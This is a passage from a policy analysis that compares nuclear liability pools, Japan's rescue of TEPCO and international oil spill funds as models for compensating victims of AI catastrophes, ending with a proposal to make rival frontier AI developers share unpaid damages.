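Congress most recently renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 2024, extending it to the end of 2065. The pool needed 80 reactors and a modest cap on liability to replace public money. Five AI developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million.

### What the layers would pay today

American Nuclear Insurers, a group of private insurance companies, sells the first layer. It covers $500 million per site, however many reactors the site has. In 2025, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, the $500 million is a lifetime limit. Each payment reduces what remains for later accidents at that site, unless the insurers agree to restore it.

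If damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one at San Onofre in California that still participates although it has closed. The industry association NEI (2026) counted 94 operating reactors in March 2026, so the total has not changed much:

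95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion

$15.0 billion + $0.5 billion = $15.5 billion

If claims and legal costs exceed that amount, each operator pays a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. That raises the total to $16.3 billion.

Victims of an accident that causes $15.5 billion of damage could wait years for much of this money. Operators pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, or about $2.3 billion across the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

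| End of year | Paid by insurance and operators so far | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.8 billion | 18% |
| 3 | $7.5 billion | 49% |
| 6 | $14.6 billion | 94% |
| 7 | $15.5 billion | 100% |

Under OpenJurist's text of *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, if the yearly limit leaves too little to pay valid claims, the NRC must seek an advance from Congress or borrow from the Treasury. Operators repay the money with interest through their later payments. This lets operators spread out the cost without making victims wait, but only if Congress approves the funds.

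If damage exceeds the cap, the act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation". The president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that damage may exceed the cap. Congress could raise the money from taxpayers or charge reactor operators more. But the act sets aside no money for this, and a later Congress could decide to pay less than the full amount.

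Reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the pool and still have something close to the 1957 arrangement. The operator buys at most $74 million of insurance, the government covers damage above that up to $560 million, and nobody owes more. Larger modular reactors can be grouped, so six 120-megawatt units at one plant count as a single reactor and their operator pays one charge instead of six. These rules make small reactors cheaper to run, but a growing industry could add plants without adding much to the pool.

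### One company to sue

A reactor's designer, the maker of a faulty valve or a maintenance contractor could be liable for an accident, as well as the operator. Under the Price-Anderson system, the operator's insurance and the pool pay on behalf of anyone who is legally liable, which is known as channeling. Victims can therefore claim from the operator without working out which company was at fault. In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, the same cover protected the owners, engineers and equipment suppliers.

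Channeling would spare AI victims some of the likely disputes over whether a developer, a business that built a product on its model, or a user is liable. It also means a careless supplier does not have to pay victims, so the operator must police its suppliers through contracts and inspections.

All American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner near a reactor cannot claim on ordinary insurance. The act provides another source of payment. Insurers that exclude AI losses leave a similar gap in businesses' policies, but no equivalent scheme fills it.

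Since 1966, operators have also had to give up most of their legal defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC must first decide that the accident released a substantial amount of radiation outside the site and caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage there. Victims then have to prove only that the release caused their injury or damage, and how much it cost them. The operator cannot argue that it was careful or that the victim was careless. It also cannot argue that the victim sued too late, if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause.

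Many claims could still fail because victims cannot prove that the accident caused their illness. Radiation can cause cancers that appear years later and look the same as cancers with other causes. The waiver also applies only if the NRC decides that an accident qualifies, and it found that Three Mile Island did not. Smaller accidents fall under state law, although almost every state now holds operators strictly liable.

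Federal courts handle the claims. If a court finds that they may exceed the cap, insurers and operators cannot pay more than 15% of the cap without the court's approval. The court must also approve a plan that sets priorities among claims and reserves money for injuries that appear later. The Manville asbestos trust, by contrast, at first paid claims in the order they arrived.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap as constitutional in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that the act was a reasonably just substitute for the right to sue for full damages, as it had held about workers' compensation in *White*. The Court relied partly on Congress's commitment to take action if the money ran out. A cap on AI developers' liability without a fund or a similar commitment would be harder to defend on those grounds.

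### What Three Mile Island cost

The reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Insurers were already able to pay when Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, which brought back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

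These payments were fast because insurers can give emergency help without asking anyone to drop a claim. The lawsuits took much longer, and the last ended in 2003. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million, or about half of the $140 million of private insurance available at the time. Claims made up $42 million of that total and expenses $29 million.

No American reactor accident has caused damage above the first layer, so operators have never had to pay into the second. Between 1957 and 2018, insurers handled 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, including the $71 million. Three Mile Island was an easy test because the accident caused no detectable health effects. It showed that insurers could pay quickly for hotel rooms and lost wages, but collecting $15 billion from competing companies would be much harder.

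### If an operator does not pay its share

Each operator signs a contract with American Nuclear Insurers promising to pay any charge that falls due. Operators do not normally deposit money in advance, and even a large company could have difficulty paying when asked. The owner of 20 reactors would owe up to $494 million a year and $3.2 billion in total.

The draft report that Hanson approved concluded from operators' finances that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor each year. The present limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range. The NRC can also let an owner of several reactors pay less in a given year if the full charge would cause undue hardship, but the owner must pay the rest later with interest.

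According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), American Nuclear Insurers had agreed to cover up to three operator defaults, or $30 million, in one year and then try to recover the money. Any further defaults would reduce what the pool could pay. At today's rates, $30 million would cover one reactor's annual charge, with $5.3 million left over.

If an operator defaults, the others do not have to make up the difference, unlike the members of New York's failed group trusts. This protects healthy companies from a chain of failures but leaves victims with a shortfall. The act lets the NRC cover it by guaranteeing the payments, though the NRC would again need funds from Congress. In return, the NRC can take a legal claim on the defaulting operator's plant and revenue or provide for the automatic loss of its license. These threats are useful because a working reactor keeps earning money even if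 its owner is bankrupt. AI developers in the United States have no comparable license.

Reactor ownership complicates collection. In 2004, limited liability companies held the licenses for 31 of the country's 103 operating reactors, and eight subsidiaries of three corporations accounted for 27 of those 31. If one of these subsidiaries had few assets besides its reactor, its parent could refuse to pay the subsidiary's debts.

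The NRC treated these companies like any other operator. Its officials reasoned that a company able to run a reactor safely and pay to dismantle it could probably afford the charge, but GAO did not test that assumption. The private insurers, however, required a letter in which the parent or another affiliate with enough assets promised to pay if the subsidiary did not. An AI pool could ask for the same letter before admitting a developer that belongs to a larger group, but the letter would not help if the whole group failed.

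### Why operators take care

The pool gives an operator little direct reason to prevent accidents. It can pay even while the responsible company still has money. If an accident used up the whole $15.5 billion, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay $158 million of it, about 1% and the same as the owner of any other reactor. The maximum charge also doesn't depend on how safe a reactor is.

An operator can lose more from damage to its own reactor than from liability for an accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and litigation. The NRC has since required operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, sells this insurance. In 2019 NEIL also took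 on 27% of the private liability insurance in the first layer.

Cleanup insurance could weaken the incentive to avoid an accident, as full insurance does in Shavell's model. NEIL counters this partly by inspecting plants and considering how well operators run them when it sets premiums. To judge operators' performance, it draws on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reactor operators founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island.

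The institute sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and tells the industry's chief executives how their companies compare, but does not publish the grades. An accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so companies have a reason to object to a poor performer even if they don't compete with it.

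In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with improving how companies ran their reactors, but he concluded that its influence depended on the threat of government action. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, managers failed to act on years of criticism from the institute. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company replaced its leaders only after the institute took its complaints to the board.

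Reactors have since become much more reliable, and NEI reports that they have run at more than 90% of capacity on average since 1999. It is hard to tell how much the institute contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners earn more when their reactors run more.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), by the economist Catherine Hausman, provides better evidence on ownership. About half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and Hausman compared their safety before and after the sales with safety at reactors that had not changed hands. Safety improved after the sales. The new owners could keep more of the profit from a reactor that ran without interruption, so the profit motive may have helped. But both groups still had to satisfy the NRC, so the study does not show what owners would have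 done without a regulator.

AI developers compete directly for customers and keep their methods secret, so they would be more reluctant than reactor operators to let a rival's engineers inspect their work. But the public might blame all of them for one developer's disaster, which would give them the same reason as reactor operators to monitor each other.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap lets operators avoid the full cost of the risk they create, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. According to the EBSCO reference entry on the act, critics also object that it protects operators even after negligence or misconduct. Supporters reply that victims get quick, certain payment at little cost to taxpayers, and that the government has paid nothing for accidents at large reactors.

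That last point is weaker than it sounds, because an insurer that has never paid a claim has still provided something of value. The industry says that companies would probably not build reactors without a limit on liability. If so, the limit must be worth a lot to them.

Estimates of the subsidy differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

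The draft report to Congress collected operators' models of worst-case accidents at their plants, in which the economic cost outside the plant ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. The largest of these costs would exceed today's $16.3 billion cap by about $40 billion. The value of the cap depends on how likely such an accident is.

| Chance of the accident per reactor each year | Expected damage above the cap, per reactor each year |
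|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $40,000 |

The chance of a severe nuclear accident is too small to measure directly, so any estimate of the subsidy from a liability cap depends largely on an estimate of that risk. The same would be true of a liability cap for AI developers.

The damage could also be larger than in these models. According to the same draft, the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, more than three times the worst figure in the American models. That total includes cleanup and other costs, so it is not directly comparable with claims from the public.

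### Fukushima and the company Japan kept alive

Japanese law makes the operator of a reactor strictly liable for all the damage it causes, without a cap. But when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to carry only 120 billion yen (about $1.1 billion) of cover for the site. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put the damage to the public above $90 billion, over 80 times the required cover.

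TEPCO could not have paid that without going bankrupt. Many victims might then have received little, because Japanese law gave the company's bondholders priority over people with damages claims. The company would also have been unable to cool the damaged reactors.

The government kept TEPCO in business instead. In 2011 it created a public body, financed by government bonds, that gives the company money to pay claims. TEPCO repays the money over many years out of its profits, and Japan's other nuclear operators also contribute. In 2012 the government put 1 trillion yen into the company and took control of it. TEPCO has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation.

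The other operators had not agreed before the accident to share TEPCO's costs. Japan in effect created a pool afterward, once it knew the size of the loss, and the government lent the money that victims needed immediately. Because TEPCO's liability was unlimited, victims could claim everything they had lost, and the government's money helped pay those claims.

The rescue also spared TEPCO's lenders and shareholders losses they might otherwise have borne. The lenders avoided a bankruptcy, and the shareholders kept a diluted stake. The other operators could recover their contributions through electricity prices, so households paid part of the bill. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to charge a careless company higher interest.

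In the United States, liability for an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. Operators would owe a separate charge for each of those three reactors, which adds up to nearly $500 million for every reactor in the country. If the damage to the public were $90 billion, Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $42 billion.

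Japan could rescue TEPCO in this way because the company could repay the government over decades from its electricity sales. It supplied the Tokyo region, where most customers had no other supplier at the time. An AI developer's customers could switch to a competitor within days of a disaster, so a government that rescued the developer would be much less likely to get its money back.

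## Oil spill funds and shipowners with few assets

TEPCO could repay the Japanese government over decades because it still had power stations and customers after the accident. A company whose oil tanker sinks may have nothing left, because shipping groups often put each ship in a separate company so that people with claims against one ship cannot collect from the others. The insurance payout for the ship itself usually goes to the bank that financed it. The Erika, which broke up off Brittany in 1999, belonged to a single-ship company in Malta.

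Suppose the ship is an old tanker worth $10 million. In Shavell's model, its owner treats a $1 billion spill as a $10 million loss and spends too little on repairs.

Governments began to address the problem of shipowners with too few assets to pay for oil spills after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Their treaties now require shipowners to carry insurance and companies that receive oil to pay into two funds. The United States did not join and runs its own fund.

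### Three layers of money

The shipowner is strictly liable for the damage but can normally limit what it owes to an amount based on the ship's size, according to IOPC Funds (2025), the London organization that runs both funds. An owner loses this right only if it caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to the limit. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt.

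The treaties set the limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit based on several currencies. The table uses the exchange rate in IOPC Funds' *Claims Information Pack*, and its figure for the largest ships' limit comes from the insurer Steamship Mutual.

| Layer | Who pays | Most available for one spill, including the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurance | The owner, through premiums | SDR 4.51 million ($6.3 million) for small ships, up to SDR 89.77 million ($125 million) for the largest |
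| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil in 123 member countries | SDR 203 million ($284 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies that receive oil in 34 of those countries | SDR 750 million ($1.05 billion) |

The oil companies' share therefore depends heavily on the size of the ship. If a small tanker causes $100 million of damage, its insurer pays $6.3 million and the 1992 Fund pays $93.7 million. If one of the largest tankers causes the same damage, its insurer pays the full $100 million.

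The 1992 Fund also pays when nobody can find the owner. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know for certain who owned it. Angola arrested the tug involved, but it later escaped. By the end of 2025 the fund had paid victims about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly $6.5 million), according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

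The fund does not cover damage from an act of war. On June 30, 2026, the Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker under international sanctions, ran aground off Oman with about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil. It had reported difficulties three weeks earlier after an apparent blast, but nobody had claimed responsibility for an attack. IOPC Funds told Reuters it would not be involved in the clean-up costs because the spill was being treated as an "act of war", according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). No recognized Western insurer covered the ship. Reporters could not reach its listed owner, a company in Shanghai, according to MarineLink's *Crude Oil Spills From Shadow Fleet Tanker Off Oman* (2026).

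A similar exclusion could defeat the purpose of an AI pool. If a foreign government used an AI model to shut down a power grid, the pool might owe the victims nothing, even if it had plenty of money.

### Charging oil companies after a spill

A company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in one year. Contributors make two kinds of payment (IOPC Funds, 2025). In most years they top up a general fund, which covers administration and the first SDR 4 million of each spill. For a larger spill, the member governments set a special charge at the same rate per tonne for every contributor.

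For example, after the Marine Honour leaked oil in Singapore in June 2024, the governments decided to collect £15 million by March 2026. Contributors had received about 1.44 billion tonnes of oil in 2023, so the charge was just over one penny per tonne. A company that had received 10 million tonnes owed about £104,000.

The charge always depends on oil received in the year before the spill, so a company cannot reduce its bill by importing less afterward or by leaving the business. An AI pool could use the same rule to stop developers from quitting to avoid paying after another member's disaster, although the rule could not make a bankrupt developer pay.

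Collecting in stages also lets the fund correct its estimates. It charged contributors £118 million for the Erika spill between 2000 and 2003 and returned £51.2 million in 2012 and 2014, once it knew how much it had to pay.

Governments must report which companies received oil, but some do not. At the end of 2025, 30 member countries had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's went back 26 years. The fund can now bill companies using estimates. It also delays payments to public authorities, but not to private victims, in countries that are at least two years behind on their reports. Contributors have paid 98% of what they owe.

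### The Erika and the fear of paying too much

When valid claims exceed the money available, the 1992 Fund must pay everyone the same proportion of their loss:

share paid = money available ÷ total valid claims

The fund knows from the start how much money is available, but may not know the total claims for years. For the Erika spill, the owner's insurer would pay up to $12.5 million and the fund up to $185 million, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Erika*. The oil reached beaches in a region that depends on tourism and fishing, and nobody knew how many hotels, campsites and oyster farmers would claim.

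Suppose $185 million is available and claims eventually reach $370 million. Each claimant should get 50% of their claim. If the fund pays the first $100 million of claims in full, only $85 million remains for the other $270 million, and later claimants get about 31%. The Manville trust made this mistake with its asbestos victims. The oil fund avoided it by paying a low share of each claim at first and raising the share later.

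| Date | Share of each agreed loss paid to Erika victims |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% |
| January 2001 | 60% |
| Later in 2001 | 80% |
| 2003 | 100% |

The fund raised payments to 80% of agreed losses after sales tax records helped show how much the tourist industry had lost, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments*. By September 2002 the claims office had received 6,248 claims for €161 million and had assessed 91% of them. IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2002) still recommended keeping payments at 80%, because others had filed claims in court. A hotel with an agreed loss of €50,000 would have received €25,000 at first, €15,000 after the increase, and the last €10,000 about three years after the spill.

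IOPC Funds' *Revision of Maximum Amount of Compensation Available under the 1992 Conventions* (2000) records a remark by Britain's delegation in early 2000 that the compensation system had worked in recent cases because governments, insurers and, for the Erika, private companies had advanced money to claimants in difficulty. The French government and the oil company Total, which had in effect chartered the Erika, also agreed to collect on their own claims only if money remained after everyone else had been paid. Without that concession, the fund could not have promised to pay the other victims in full so soon.

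### The Prestige and the victims the fund could not cover

The Prestige broke up off northwestern Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which also reached France and Portugal. The insurer and the 1992 Fund had €171.5 million for victims in all three countries, €22.8 million of it from the insurer. In May 2003 the fund decided to pay only 15% of each loss for the time being. France's environment minister said on television that the decision was premature, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*.

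But the low figure turned out to be about right. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court awarded about €1.44 billion for losses, including €554 million for moral damage and harm to nature, which the fund does not cover. The fund then calculated the Spanish claimants' final share at 15.22%, according to IOPC Funds (2022).

Most Spanish victims received more than 15% of their claims, because the government passed decrees that provided money to compensate them in full (IOPC Funds (2018)). Taxpayers covered the difference. The French government used a cheaper method. It let the other claimants be paid first, and they received 30%. Suppose a fund has €15 million for claims of €100 million, half of them from the government. If all claimants are paid at the same rate, each gets 15%. If the government waits, the private victims share the €15 million among claims of €50 million and get 30%.

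A government could do the same after an AI disaster by letting other victims be paid first. Its emergency costs might be among the largest claims, so this would leave more money for those victims without a new law or a new fund.

The Prestige spill also happened too early to benefit from higher limits that governments had already agreed on. In 2000 they had raised the 1992 Fund's maximum from SDR 135 million to SDR 203 million, but only for spills from November 2003. In May 2003, the month of the 15% decision, they adopted the Supplementary Fund, which IOPC Funds' *Text of Conventions* (2025) describes as an optional third tier. At the exchange rate used for the Prestige, its SDR 750 million limit would have been about €953 million, enough to cover the €885 million the court awarded for pollution damage.

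By the end of 2025, the Supplementary Fund had never had to pay for a spill. It is meant to let victims be paid in full from the outset by making claims much less likely to reach the compensation limit. But most members of the 1992 Fund have not joined it, including India, which receives more of the oil that counts toward contributions than any other member.

### The shipowners' mutual insurers

Most shipowners buy their liability insurance from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. The main clubs belong to the International Group, whose members cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). One proposal would have AI developers form a similar mutual.

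The clubs compete for members but share large claims. Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27* (2025), from one of the clubs, gives the current layers. If a ship causes $300 million of damage:

- its own club pays the first $10 million
- all the clubs share the next $90 million, in proportions that reflect their size and claims records
- outside reinsurers pay the other $200 million

The main reinsurance runs up to $2.35 billion, with another $1 billion above it. According to UK P&I Club, the clubs keep some of the reinsured risk through Hydra, a Bermuda reinsurer they jointly own, and share any gap that the reinsurance market leaves. After a bad year, a club can demand more money from its members. An owner that leaves usually has to pay to be released from later demands.

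Each type of ship has its own reinsurance charge, based on that type's claims. For 2026/27, the rate for container ships rose by 15% to $1.02 per gross ton, while the rate for tankers carrying crude and other heavy oils fell by 8% to $0.58, according to Steamship Mutual. The charge for a large tanker of 150,000 gross tons would be about $86,000. But an expensive accident can affect the charges for all types. After a container ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, reinsurance became more expensive the next year for every category of ship, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*.

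Shipowners share the cost of claims through their insurance clubs, so they have reason to want careless owners kept out. Clubs inspect ships and base an owner's premium partly on its past claims. Ship accidents are frequent enough for those records to be informative, unlike catastrophes at AI developers.

Mutual insurance does not automatically protect victims when a member cannot pay. Club rules normally require an owner to pay a claim before the club reimburses it, so a club might owe nothing if its member went bankrupt first. The oil treaty overrides this rule, but only up to the owner's liability limit. The Spanish courts went further and held the Prestige's insurer liable up to the $1 billion limit of its policy. The insurer accused them of bypassing an international treaty (London P&I Club, 2017), and litigation over the award continued for years in English courts. A mutual for AI developers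 would need to give victims a direct claim on the whole policy, or a member's bankruptcy could leave them without its insurance as well.

### When customers pay

A spill does little harm to the companies that pay for it, because they did not own the ship and the world keeps buying oil. They are therefore more reliable contributors than nuclear operators, whose reactors might have to close after an accident elsewhere, or AI developers, whose share prices would probably fall together. There are also many of them, and each pays little per tonne of oil. The largest single charge for the Prestige spill, £75 million in 2004, came to about 5.5 pence per tonne.

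That low cost depends on losses being small. The funds have paid out £823 million since 1978. Covering a $200 billion disaster would require a charge of about $140 per tonne on the same 1.4 billion tonnes, and the Supplementary Fund's $1.05 billion limit would cover only about 0.5% of the loss.

The main disadvantage is that the companies that pay into the fund do not run the ships, and their contributions do not depend on which ships they hire. Suppose a refiner receives 1% of the oil, and so pays 1% of the fund's costs. It can save £500,000 by hiring a worse tanker, which adds one percentage point to the chance of a spill that would cost the fund £100 million. This raises the fund's expected costs by £1 million, but the refiner's share is only £10,000, so it hires the worse ship.

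Uninsured ships make the problem worse. The "dark fleet", which often carries oil under sanctions, now has between 600 and 1,100 tankers, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. Member governments have expressed deep concern about the financial risk to the funds (BIMCO's *IOPC Funds Meeting in London* (2025)). A refiner that buys oil carried by the dark fleet pays the same charge per tonne as one that uses only well-insured ships.

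Owners of small tankers have voluntarily agreed to refund the 1992 Fund for compensation it pays above their treaty limit of SDR 4.51 million, until their own share of the cost reaches SDR 20 million ($28 million) per spill. The insurer of the Terranova, a tanker of 498 gross tons that sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, will reimburse the fund on these terms. More than 41,000 people and organizations have filed claims over the spill, and the fund expects the total to exceed SDR 20 million.

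French courts also found that Total, the shipowner's customer, had been reckless in approving the Erika for its cargo. They fined it €375,000 and made it liable for damages along with several others. The treaty normally protects whoever charters a ship, but not if they were reckless. Unlike contributions to the fund, this liability gives an oil company a reason to check a tanker.

An AI pool could charge the businesses that use frontier models, since those businesses would still exist after one developer failed. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers international pooled compensation of this kind but warns that rivalry between governments would make it hard to agree on. Oil spill victims can collect from the oil funds even if the shipowner is in another country or unknown, and similar coverage would be just as useful to people harmed by a foreign developer's model. But hospitals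 and banks are even less able to judge the safety of a frontier model than refiners are to judge a tanker, so charging them would do little to make developers careful.

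## Making all developers liable for what one cannot pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed making rival developers pay when one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, modeled the idea on the state guaranty funds that cover failed insurers. Rival developers know how frontier models are built and how they fail, so they can judge a model's safety in a way that hospitals and banks cannot.

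Friedman wants the rule to compensate victims and also make developers safer. A developer that slows down to work on safety may lose customers and investors to rivals that don't slow down. He quotes Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as saying he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realized they were coming whether or not he took part. Regulators know less than developers and act more slowly, so Friedman would give developers a financial reason to restrain one another.

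### How the rule would work

A court would first have to find a developer liable for a catastrophe. If the damages exceeded what that developer could pay, every other frontier developer would owe a share of the rest. These developers would pay nothing until then, so this is an after-the-event assessment. If insurers began to sell cover for AI catastrophes, that insurance would pay before the other developers did.

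The proposal does not specify when a developer is liable, and Friedman accepts that it would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. A strict liability law like the Future of Life Institute's model bill could set that rule.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula that includes the computing power a developer uses, its revenue from AI, and the number of parameters in its models, which are the numerical values a model learns in training. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, similarly uses formulas to set what each bank pays.

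A law would also have to define "frontier developer." If it set the threshold at a fixed amount of computing power, a company could train a model just below it and owe nothing. A lower threshold would bring in more companies, but many would have little money to contribute.

### Five developers and one disaster

Suppose there are five developers like the one in the earlier example. Each has $50 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion disaster, and could spend $1 billion to cut the chance of that disaster from 2% to 1%. If one of them causes a disaster, it pays its $50 billion and the other four pay $37.5 billion each. The victims receive all $200 billion, four times what they would get without the pool.

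The precaution would still save the careless developer only $0.5 billion, so the developer has no reason to spend $1 billion on it. The remaining $1.5 billion of benefit now goes to its rivals instead of the victims.

The pool does affect whether a company enters the business at all. Without a pool, a careless developer expects to lose $1 billion, so it would build a system worth $1.5 billion to it. With the pool, it must also expect to pay for its rivals:

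4 rivals × 2% × $150 billion = $12 billion in expected unpaid damages

25% × $12 billion = $3 billion

The developer's total expected cost is $4 billion, equal to the expected harm from its own system, so it would stay out. This holds for any number of developers if they are alike and can all pay. But a company that has already joined would have no such reason to hold back its next model unless the formula raised its share.

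### When the other developers start paying

Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is an exhaustion threshold: the developer responsible for the harm must lose everything before the others pay. The precaution in the example therefore saves the careless developer as much as it did before. Friedman also points out that developers with limited assets already take risks whose losses fall on others. The pool would shift those losses from the public to rival developers, who could press a careless developer to change.

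He doubts, however, that exhaustion is always the best rule. A developer might be close to a breakthrough in safety when it fails, and its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. He offers several alternatives:

- a fixed sum, above which the others start paying
- a percentage of what the responsible developer could pay
- a decision by a government agency
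- exhaustion as the normal rule, with exceptions

Any of these would weaken the incentive to be careful. If the others started paying once damages passed $20 billion, they would owe $45 billion each, and the precaution would save the developer that caused the disaster only $0.2 billion. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as a loan that this developer must repay, and denying it government grants or legal protections. A loan could more than restore the incentive. If the developer expected to repay all $180 billion from later profits, a disaster would cost it $200 billion and the precaution would save it $2 billion. But it could repay only if customers stayed, which is much less certain for an AI developer than it was for Tokyo's electricity company.

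Bankruptcy also does not have to break up a research team. Johns-Manville kept operating after it filed. A court could cancel the shareholders' stake in a developer while its staff kept working, so a lower threshold would mainly protect the shareholders.

An exhaustion rule would have to define when a developer has nothing left. Anthropic has about $210 billion in cash, and its shares are worth about $1.4 trillion. If it had to sell new shares before its rivals paid anything, the rivals might never have to pay for a $300 billion disaster. If the rivals had to start paying when Anthropic's cash ran out, they would be protecting its shareholders. Waiting for a bankruptcy court to settle the question could take years, as it did for Johns-Manville's victims.

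Rivals could also end up paying for a developer's other debts. In the earlier example, the bankrupt developer has enough to pay its victims' $200 billion in full, but its computing suppliers claim the same amount. The victims would therefore get only half from the developer, and rivals would have to pay the rest. A law could prevent this by putting victims ahead of suppliers, as state laws do for the policyholders of failed insurers.

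### What the formula would reward

The precaution could become worthwhile if it also reduced the developer's share of its rivals' unpaid damages. If the share fell from 25% to 20%, the developer would save 5% of $12 billion, or $0.6 billion. Adding the original $0.5 billion brings the total to $1.1 billion, slightly more than the precaution costs.

That incentive would shrink as other developers became careful, because they would leave less in unpaid damages to share. A fall from 25% to 20% means the formula treats a careful developer as three-quarters as risky as a careless one, although the precaution halves the risk. The table shows how much the next developer to take the precaution would save in total.

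| Developers already careful | Saving if the formula counts a careful developer as three-quarters as risky | Saving if it counts a careful developer as half as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.10 billion | $1.79 billion |
| 1 | $1.05 billion | $1.73 billion |
| 2 | $0.99 billion | $1.66 billion |
| 3 | $0.92 billion | $1.55 billion |
| 4 | $0.85 billion | $1.40 billion |

With the less accurate formula, two developers would spend the $1 billion and the third would not. With the accurate one, all five would.

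Friedman's suggested inputs would not produce either column. A developer that took the precaution would have the same computing power, parameters and revenue as before, so its share would stay at 25%. Its share could even rise, because testing and monitoring a model also use computing power. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of Friedman's argument, mentions only computing power and revenue, which have the same weakness.

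Friedman himself warns that a safety rule based on a fixed number of parameters could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs can be just as capable at a smaller size. A formula that uses parameters to set each developer's share has the same weakness. His inputs measure the size of a developer's business, so the formula would discourage growth more than carelessness, although a larger business may well be able to do more harm. The FDIC can check its formulas against a long record of bank failures, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

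Asking people who know the developers might work better. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes setting fees for a government insurance program by surveying experts, including the developers. The survey would use Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory, this encourages people to answer honestly even when nobody can check the answers. But developers in a pool could lower their own shares by making rivals look dangerous. In the example, a five-point cut in its share is worth $0.6 billion to a careless developer, so the reward for honesty would have to be very large.

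### Why developers might agree to be careful

Friedman relies less on the formula than on agreements between developers. Without a pool, an agreement that all five take the precaution would cost each developer $1 billion and save it $0.5 billion, so nobody would sign. With the pool, each would also save its quarter share of the reduction in its rivals' unpaid damages:

4 rivals × 1% × $150 billion × 25% = $1.5 billion

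Each would spend $1 billion and save $2 billion in all, even if the formula gave no credit for care. The best argument for shared liability is that it would make a precaution no developer wants to take alone worthwhile for all of them together.

The other developers could also put pressure on one that refused to sign. If it signed, the other four would save $1.5 billion between them, so they could pay it the $0.5 billion it would lose by signing and still gain $1 billion. But each of the four would save only $0.375 billion, so none would pay the full $0.5 billion alone, and each would prefer to leave the cost to the others.

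Friedman expects similar cooperation on alignment technology, which detects and prevents dangerous behavior in AI systems. Any number of developers can use the same tool, and rivals can easily copy it after release, so it is hard to profit from. Developers who paid for one another's disasters would have a reason to build these tools and give them away. They might also agree on safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

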